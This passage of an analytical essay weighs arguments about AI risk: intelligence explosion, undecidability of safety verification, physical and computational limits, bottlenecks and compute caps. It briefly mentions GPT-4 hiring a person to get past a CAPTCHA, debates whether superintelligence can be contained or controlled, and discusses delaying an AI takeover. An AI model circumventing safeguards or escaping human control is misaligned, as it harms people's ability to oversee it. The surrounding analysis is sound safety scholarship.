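Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience how GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, turned to a website where people hire others for small jobs. Readers of such a story can reasonably ask how much the testers set up and how much the model did unprompted, and they don't need to define "will" to answer.

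Whether machines are conscious matters for other reasons. A conscious machine might deserve moral consideration, and if a machine cannot have intentions, the blame for what it does presumably falls on the people who built or used it.

### Tools and "normal technology"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks titled a post "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". AI is certainly a tool if a tool is anything that people build for a purpose, but tools in this sense can cause harm, as Knight Capital's trading software did. If a tool is something that does only what its user directs, an agent that works for hours without approval may not be one. It is a mistake to use the first sense to show that AI is a tool and then switch to the second to show that it is safe.

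Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are more careful. They present their title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They also stipulate that "normal" covers technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, so calling AI normal doesn't mean its effects will be small or harmless. Steam boilers were normal in this sense, and their explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century.

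Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, in the foreseeable future. If such a system did appear in that time, their prediction would be wrong, even if they said the system was not really AI.

Their evidence concerns how technologies spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as language models, from building products with it, such as code editors, and from the slower process of people adopting and adapting to those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. These are good reasons to expect the economy to change more slowly than test scores do.

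*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects to inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. It also disputes the view that controlling AI will not require technical breakthroughs. Slow adoption is a weak reason to expect safety. It limits the harm that products can do through their customers, but an agent running on its developer's own computers can cause harm before there are any customers.

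The label may mislead people. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, admires it as a catchphrase and expects it to provoke "constructive misinterpretation". The reviewer adds that the argument is not a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

People have also used a definition to argue that AI will transform the world very quickly. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good concluded, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided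 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Part of this follows. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. This assumes that a better machine is possible and that the first one has the time and materials it needs. Good also compared the machine with any one person, but thousands of people contribute to a modern computer. A machine that surpassed each of them might not surpass all of them together, unless many copies of it could cooperate.

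The definition does not show that anyone will build the machine. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* records Good's separate forecast that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure is not evidence against the rest of his argument, which concerns what would happen once the machine existed.

The definition also doesn't determine how far improvement would go. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after 50 generations the latest is about 117 times as good as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

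The speed of self-improvement depends on how long each generation takes to design and build. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take about two years. If each generation also needs six months to manufacture new chips, the total is about seven years. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that an AI might design a faster processor in an instant, but someone would still have to run a chip factory, which needs enormous amounts of energy, materials and specialised equipment.

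Better software might avoid that delay, since it can run on existing chips. MIRI reports that Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, partly because a program that improves its own planning could far surpass people before the gains ran out. He may be right, but that would depend on how much each round of improvement adds and what resources it takes, which researchers can try to measure.

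### Replacing the word

A simple test for all these arguments is to replace the disputed word with a description of behaviour and see whether the conclusion still follows. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* similarly suggests "efficiency" as a better term than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. MIRI also notes that Bostrom's argument would still work without words such as "goals" and "beliefs".

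| Original claim | With the word replaced | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligent machine would not pursue a monstrous goal | A machine that predicts and plans well would not pursue a monstrous goal | Good planning brings good goals with it |
| A machine without a will cannot seek power | A machine without conscious desires cannot act in ways that gain it resources and keep it running | Only conscious desires produce such actions |
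| AI is a tool, so it is safe | Software that people built for a purpose does nothing they would object to | The software does what they intended |
| An ultraintelligent machine would start an intelligence explosion | A machine that designs better than any person would quickly lead to far better machines | The gains stay large and each round is fast |

The test does not suit every question. If people are arguing about whether a machine can suffer, a description of its behaviour leaves out what they disagree about.

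A defender of Pinker could also define "intelligent" more richly, so that an intelligent machine understands what people want, gives weight to all their interests and asks before doing anything drastic. The conclusion then holds, because such a machine would not turn anyone into paperclips. But this definition is a specification, and developers would still have to find out how to build a machine that meets it and how to tell whether they had succeeded.

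## Undecidability theorems and the claim that AI can never be made safe

A developer with a complete specification of a safe machine would still have to find out whether a particular machine met it. Some researchers think a mathematical theorem makes this impossible. If they are right, nobody can ever know that an advanced AI is safe.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or run forever.

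To prove this, suppose a perfect checker exists. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. One example, from Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check.

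### From a safety checker to the halting problem

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each one may run. One rule is that no program may ever open a certain safe. Now take any program *M* and write a new one that does the following:

1. Simulate *M* without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.
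2. If *M* stops, open the safe.

The new program opens the safe if *M* stops and leaves it shut if *M* runs forever. We could therefore use a perfect safety checker to find out whether *M* stops, and since *M* could be any program, this would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other forbidden actions. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model that advocates violence only if some other program stops. The post calls it "a mathematical fact" that even simple forms of alignment are impossible, though it adds that people should not give up.

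The full argument runs like this:

1. An AI system is a program, and safety is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.
2. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.
3. Therefore nobody can build a test that correctly sorts all AI systems into safe and unsafe.
4. Therefore nobody can build an AI and know that it is safe.

Rice's theorem implies that no test can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. To conclude that nobody can build a safe AI, we also need the premise that building one requires such a test.

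Brcic and Yampolskiy list several safety results of this kind in their survey, including "unverifiability" and "uncontainability", which both follow from Rice's theorem. They conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Yampolskiy had argued that people cannot safely stay in control of a superior intelligence, using a proof about agents that take orders literally. He and Brcic point out that this proof would apply equally to controlling another person, or oneself.

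### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

The argument from Rice's theorem would also imply that nobody could build a calculator and know that it adds, since adding two numbers correctly is a property that some programs have and others lack. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, explains the mistake by comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

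Harder cases can look almost the same as easy ones. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on forever, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two numbers of a certain kind:

| Kind of number | Will the program ever open the safe? |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | No, because any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both of these are odd |
| Numbers with an odd number of prime factors | No, according to a proof from September 2026 |
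| Prime numbers | Still unknown in November 2026 |

The odd-number program runs forever, so no amount of testing could show that it never opens the safe, yet the proof takes one line.

Pérez-Acle's example, the version with prime numbers, is a program that is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true. Anyone who proved the program safe would have proved the conjecture. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test that people can feasibly run.

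The remaining version is weaker because it allows 8, which has three prime factors (2 × 2 × 2). According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, a mathematician proved in 2024 that this weaker conjecture holds for all sufficiently large even numbers if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then helped to prove it without either condition, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result. This made it possible, by the end of September 2026, to certify a program that nobody could certify in August.

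Gumbau Mezquita points out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no given set of axioms is enough to prove that every safe program is safe. But a developer who cannot prove that one program is safe can write another. CSER observes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

### A machine that contains every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, try to close this gap by adding the assumption that a superintelligence will include every program that a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing that it is safe would then mean guaranteeing that all those programs are safe.

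CSER replies that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a superhuman system would have little reason to run them, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out the steps of any program, but in practice people have reasons for choosing which steps to carry out.

The assumption is also too weak to support the argument, because a machine can run every possible program and still be provably unable to do a particular thing. Suppose a computer runs whatever code anyone gives it, but its only connection to the outside is a single green light. Nobody can predict in general whether the light will come on, but the computer clearly cannot open a safe. A superintelligence would presumably have far more connections to the world, and its developers would have to show what it could do through each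 of them. That may be very difficult, but the machine's ability to run every program does not make it impossible.

### Rejecting what nobody can verify

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. It still allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Such a checker never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones.

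Programmers already use checkers of this kind. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe. One reply in *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a forum discussion, mentions the programming languages Idris and Coq. Coq accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always stops.

Pérez-Acle states the requirement exactly. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs, *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* those it does admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set *A* for which:

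*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

*A* has to include everything in *O* and nothing unsafe. If *O* is all of *P*, the gatekeeper again needs a perfect checker, but if *O* contains only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them with a simple check.

Every checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program, only slightly longer than the checker, that searches for evidence that the checker approves it and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker approved this program, the search would succeed and the program would open the safe, so the checker cannot approve it. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, which makes the program harmless even though the checker never approves it.

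Nobody is worse off without that program, but a crude checker can also reject useful ones. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a checker accepted only simple models that contained no forbidden action. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful methods could certify 98.2 per cent of all programs of up to four instructions and were never wrong.

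In another experiment, he generated 2.2 million random programs. Excluding those he could not classify, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Hard cases are therefore rare among random programs, although anyone who knows how the checker works can write one deliberately. Pérez-Acle warns that these figures do not estimate how real AI agents behave. An AI system is not a random string of instructions, and if its training rewarded it for passing a particular test, passing that test would be weaker evidence of safety.

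### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no procedure can check every AI for alignment, and conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. Their method starts from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned. If every operation preserves alignment, so does every combination of them, which gives infinitely many systems that are proved aligned.

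*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates a built-in guarantee with an image classifier whose confidence should lie between 0 and 1. The developer adds a final step that changes any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. The average of several such outputs also lies between 0 and 1, so the developer can average any number of these classifiers without a new proof. Other properties can be lost when programs are combined. For example, two programs that can each spend at most $1,000 a day can together spend $2,000.

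Melo and colleagues extend the idea to whole systems. They assume a function *J*(*i*, *o*) that determines whether output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. The system runs *J* on each output and replaces any that fails with a fallback that satisfies *J*. The final output therefore always satisfies *J*, whatever the network does, as long as the network produces an output. This is why they want AI systems that always halt. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might not, so they suggest limiting its number of steps.

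The title of their paper overstates the result, because halting alone does not make alignment decidable. A program could receive a number *n*, simulate another program for *n* steps, and misbehave if that program has stopped by then. It would always halt, but it would behave well for every *n* only if the simulated program runs forever, so deciding whether such programs are safe means solving the halting problem. For alignment to be decidable, the inputs have to be limited too, and even then, checking all 2ᴸ inputs of *L* bits is usually intractable.

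For the same reason, it doesn't help much that real computers are finite. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do in their first *T* steps must take roughly *T* steps on some of them. But this limit, too, applies to checkers that must work for all programs. A proof about one program can be far shorter than its running time, as the odd-number program shows.

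### AI that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger version of the impossibility argument. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But he replies to Melo and colleagues that an AI that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems, and that no procedure can verify a property across all of them. He also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

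The theorem does not support that conclusion. A program could print the number 1, then rewrite itself to print 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but no version would ever open the safe, and we can prove this for all versions at once. A more useful example would be an AI that accepts a change to its own code only if the change comes with a proof that it preserves some property.

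Gumbau Mezquita thinks requirements like this sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. Whether they sacrifice generality depends on how it is defined. He requires a general system to be capable of open-ended self-modification, but an AI could match people at most cognitive tasks without being able to turn into every possible program. He also says explicitly that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

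### Saying what "safe" means

Rice's theorem rules out a universal test for AI safety. If a company claimed that its software could correctly classify every possible AI system as safe or unsafe, we could reject the claim without examining the software.

For large neural networks, the more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet write down precisely what to prove. "Never opens the safe" refers to one identifiable instruction, but nobody has translated "never deceives its user" into a condition on inputs and outputs that a computer could check. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that opening the safe is a specified event and not a model of harm, and Melo and colleagues say defining *J* is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

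Harm also depends on what happens outside the computer. A developer might prove that a program recommends only medicines from an approved list, but proving that none of its recommendations will hurt a patient would require a complete and correct theory of the patient. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out more generally that we do not know the axioms of the physical world.

Even with a precisely defined property to check, a large network would be hard to verify. When engineers prove something about ordinary software, they usually know why each part is there. In a large network, training sets billions of connections, and researchers can so far explain only some of what they do. CSER likewise stresses that refuting the impossibility argument does not make AI systems predictable in practice. Rice's theorem is not evidence about whether researchers will overcome these obstacles, because it would still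 be true if every network came with a proof that it was safe.

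## Limits that do hold: physics, lower bounds and bottlenecks

Rice's theorem applies to every checker anyone could build, no matter how intelligent its makers are. Physics and mathematics set other limits of this kind, and an argument that uses one correctly can be as sound as the Patent Office's case against Newman's generator. But a real limit can lie far beyond anything people hope for or fear from AI, so we need to work out where it falls.

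### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could be in either of two states before the reset, but only one afterwards, so its entropy in the physicist's sense falls by *k* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses. Releasing heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, which gives:

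*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists came close to this minimum by moving a microscopic bead between two laser traps.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing bits. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. It therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 150 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but even at 1,000 bits per operation the chip would use about 150,000 times the minimum.

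The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Restrepo cites estimates that it performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. If so, it uses roughly 200 to 20,000 times less energy per operation than the B200. Those estimates are rough, but whatever the true figure, the brain shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

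Under Landauer's limit, the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, could power 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature. Ten billion human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations a second. Even at 1,000 erasures per operation, that sunlight could power millions of times more computing than those brains do. But the limit is a serious objection to the 10⁵⁴ operations a second that Restrepo mentions as the economy's eventual computing power. At room temperature, erasing just one bit per operation would take the output of more than seven million Suns.

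Even then, the limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps and erase almost nothing. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would make the minimum 100 times lower than at room temperature, but on Earth a perfect refrigerator would need 99 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which exactly cancels the saving.

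### Growth on a finite planet

Nothing that uses up energy or materials can grow exponentially forever on a finite planet. Some people conclude that AI progress must soon level off, but the word "soon" needs numbers. If the use of a resource multiplies by *g* each year, the time left is:

*t* = ln(limit / present use) / ln *g*

People use about 20 terawatts of energy, and the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 8,500 times that. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would take about 400 years to equal that sunlight. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and if energy use grew at that rate, it would take about ten years.

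The argument is therefore much stronger against fast growth, where the exact limit hardly matters. A limit 1,000 times higher would allow 300 more years of growth at the slower rate but only seven and a half at the faster one. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips' energy use will run into a limit within a couple of decades unless they become much more efficient.

The growth could still end at a very high level. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen points out that a runaway train never approaches the speed of light, but its operators still lose control of it. Gwern also asserts that improvements in AI will end above human level. Nothing about growth implies this, so it needs separate evidence. Some evidence comes from the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a machine can fill a warehouse.

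### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A lower bound is a theorem that any method for a task needs at least a certain number of steps. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a lower bound for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices uses *n*³ multiplications, and Strassen's method cut this to about *n*²·⁸¹. By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

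The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) describes the two halves of this result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, OpenAI published a proof that methods can get as close to 9/4 as we like. Other mathematicians re-proved it, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three of the mathematicians who re-proved it also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4. A different approach might still have done so, but a proof in November showed that no method can.

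It works by contradiction. Suppose a method beat 9/4. Someone could then use it repeatedly to compress a network of very simple parts that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A companion result shows that such networks cannot become cheaper than a certain amount, so no such method exists. The paper also gives a minimum for every size of matrix from two rows up, even if additions cost nothing:

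number of multiplications and divisions ≥ *n*²·²⁵ / 2

(The proof checker Lean covers the exponent but not this exact formula.) For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the minimum is 500 million, so no intelligence, however great, can find a general method that needs only 400 million.

The minimum is higher than an exponent of 2 would give by a factor of about the fourth root of *n*, which is 10 for matrices of this size. The schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, 2,000 times the minimum, so the theorem still allows large improvements in theory. In practice, methods with very low exponents have such large overheads that they are slower than simple ones at any size people use. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing.

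The theorem limits the cost of running AI even less, because it concerns the exact product of any two matrices. A neural network can tolerate rounding, so developers store its numbers in fewer bits. They can also activate only part of a network for each token, or train a smaller network to give equally good answers. A network with half as many connections needs about half as many multiplications per token, whatever the exponent is. To show that AI must stay expensive, someone would have to prove that a given level of ability requires some minimum number of multiplications, and nobody has.

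### Computational complexity and superintelligence

Van Rooij and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that nobody can build a human-level mind. Another argument accepts that somebody might, but denies that a superintelligence could achieve much more than people do. Gwern reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Most problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are intractable.
2. An agent can solve an intractable problem only when the problem is small.
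3. Therefore the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

For some problems, the third step is right. If each extra item on a list doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

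But such problems are usually intractable only if we insist on the best possible answer in every case. The travelling salesperson problem is a standard example, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain very little from closing that gap.

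Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. Gwern calculates from the standard rating formula that the program would win about 94 per cent of games against Carlsen at his best, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess generalized to boards of any size is intractable, but that limit applies to people as well as machines, so it doesn't prevent machines from beating people.

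Ramez Naam, whom Pinker quotes on chip factories, argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure appears to come from dividing √2 by 2. Gwern objects that the AI could reach 100 per cent by copying itself.

The calculation also leaves out what the team achieved. If a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI with an intelligence of 2, then by Naam's rule the next generation should reach 2 × √2, or about 2.83. Later generations would reach 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. In a later post, Naam starts from a designer that can build something twice as intelligent as itself, and finds that progress levels off. But even if difficulty grows exponentially, as *e* to the power of the intelligence, the same starting point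 gives a ceiling of about 3.1 times the whole team's intelligence. These ceilings also assume that each generation has the same computing power. If each had twice as much as the last, there would be no ceiling.

An agent can also avoid a hard problem by solving a different one. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need human eyesight if the owner puts barcodes on the floor, and spies who can't break a cipher can steal the key.

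Forecasting also has a limit. According to Grigoryan, nobody can forecast the weather much beyond 14 days, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. More intelligence or better data would not extend this horizon much. Suppose, for example, that the first tenfold improvement in measurements added four days to a forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before. All the improvements together would never add more than eight days. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." That is too optimistic about the weather, but people can often protect themselves from events they cannot predict. A superintelligence could not reliably predict whether it will rain on a wedding five weeks away, but it could book a hall to keep the guests dry if it does.

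Gwern's replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show how much a superintelligence would achieve in any particular field. Small advantages add up quickly in chess because a game has many moves and each takes little time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a more intelligent designer can't finish it sooner.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little we may gain from speeding up only part of a job. Suppose a fraction *p* of the original time goes on work that a machine can do *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

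1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If automation cuts a fraction *p* of a project's hours to zero, the project goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A 100-hour project with 90 hours automated still takes at least ten hours, so it can go at most ten times as fast. With 99 hours automated, the limit is 100 times.

| Share of original time automated | Speed-up if the machine is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the machine takes no time |
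|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law only adds up hours, so it is as certain as an accounting identity. But *p*, the share of the work that can be sped up, has to be measured for each job. When *p* is high, a small error in it greatly changes the maximum speedup. If we know only that *p* lies between 98 and 99.5 per cent, the maximum could be anywhere from 50 to 200 times.

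The law also assumes that the steps stay the same and happen one after another. A company that can simulate a new engine accurately may build two prototypes instead of 20, which shortens the prototyping step even though it isn't automated.

Economists reason about growth in the same way. Suppose people spend 90 per cent of their working hours making goods and 10 per cent cutting hair, and customers always want the two in the same proportion. If machines make all the goods, everyone can become a barber, and the economy can produce ten times as much of both. After that, the number of barbers limits growth. In the 1960s William Baumol described how services that are hard to speed up become relatively more expensive. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI and argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold back growth. The tenfold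 limit disappears if machines learn to cut hair, or if customers readily accept more goods instead of haircuts.

A tenfold limit still leaves room for large effects. At 2 per cent growth a year, an economy takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. If automation achieved that in ten years, growth would average 26 per cent a year. Anyone who cites bottlenecks to show that AI will have modest effects therefore needs evidence that *p* will stay small or rise slowly.

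### Research that AI does alone

OpenAI's measurements of its own research show how quickly such fractions can change. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks its coding agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase may not reflect ability alone.

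These numbers are shares of tasks, but *p* in Amdahl's formula is a share of time. Using them as *p* would give a maximum speed-up of 1.3 times in March and 1.85 times in October, which could be too high. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of four three-hour tasks that agents attempt and 28 hours of other work. If agents complete 46 per cent of those tasks, they save about 5.5 hours, or 14 per cent of the week, and the maximum speed-up is only 1.16 times.

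The task figures can also understate the time saved. If an agent does a six-hour task but needs ten minutes of help, the task does not count as done without help, even though the researcher saved nearly six hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Deciding what to research may be one of them, since high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that agents still struggle with open-ended research,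 though it calls its findings tentative.

Computing power is another bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵

Labour here includes work by AI. Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and ten times as much of both labour and computing power makes it ten times faster. METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, reasoning that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy them more computing power.

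Tadepalli describes labour and computing power as each limiting the other's usefulness, but his formula sets no maximum on the speed of progress. Under his formula, a million times as much labour, with no extra computing power, would still make progress about 2,000 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if half the time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, extra labour can at most double the speed. The two formulas give similar answers for small changes and very different ones for large changes, and nobody has yet observed a large enough change to tell which is closer to the truth.

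### Caps on computing power

There is strong evidence that a given amount of computing power does not produce a fixed amount of capability, so limiting the computing used for training would not necessarily limit what AI can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on their models.

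Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

A cap can still slow progress. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some new methods work well only in large training runs, so a cap on the size of those runs would also block some of their gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

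Another option is for companies to move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15 per cent would roughly halve the speed of software progress. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put longer-lasting policies in place.

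OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Loss falls with better pretraining methods as well as with more computing power, so a limit on loss would cover some progress that a cap on computing misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable by improving that later stage.
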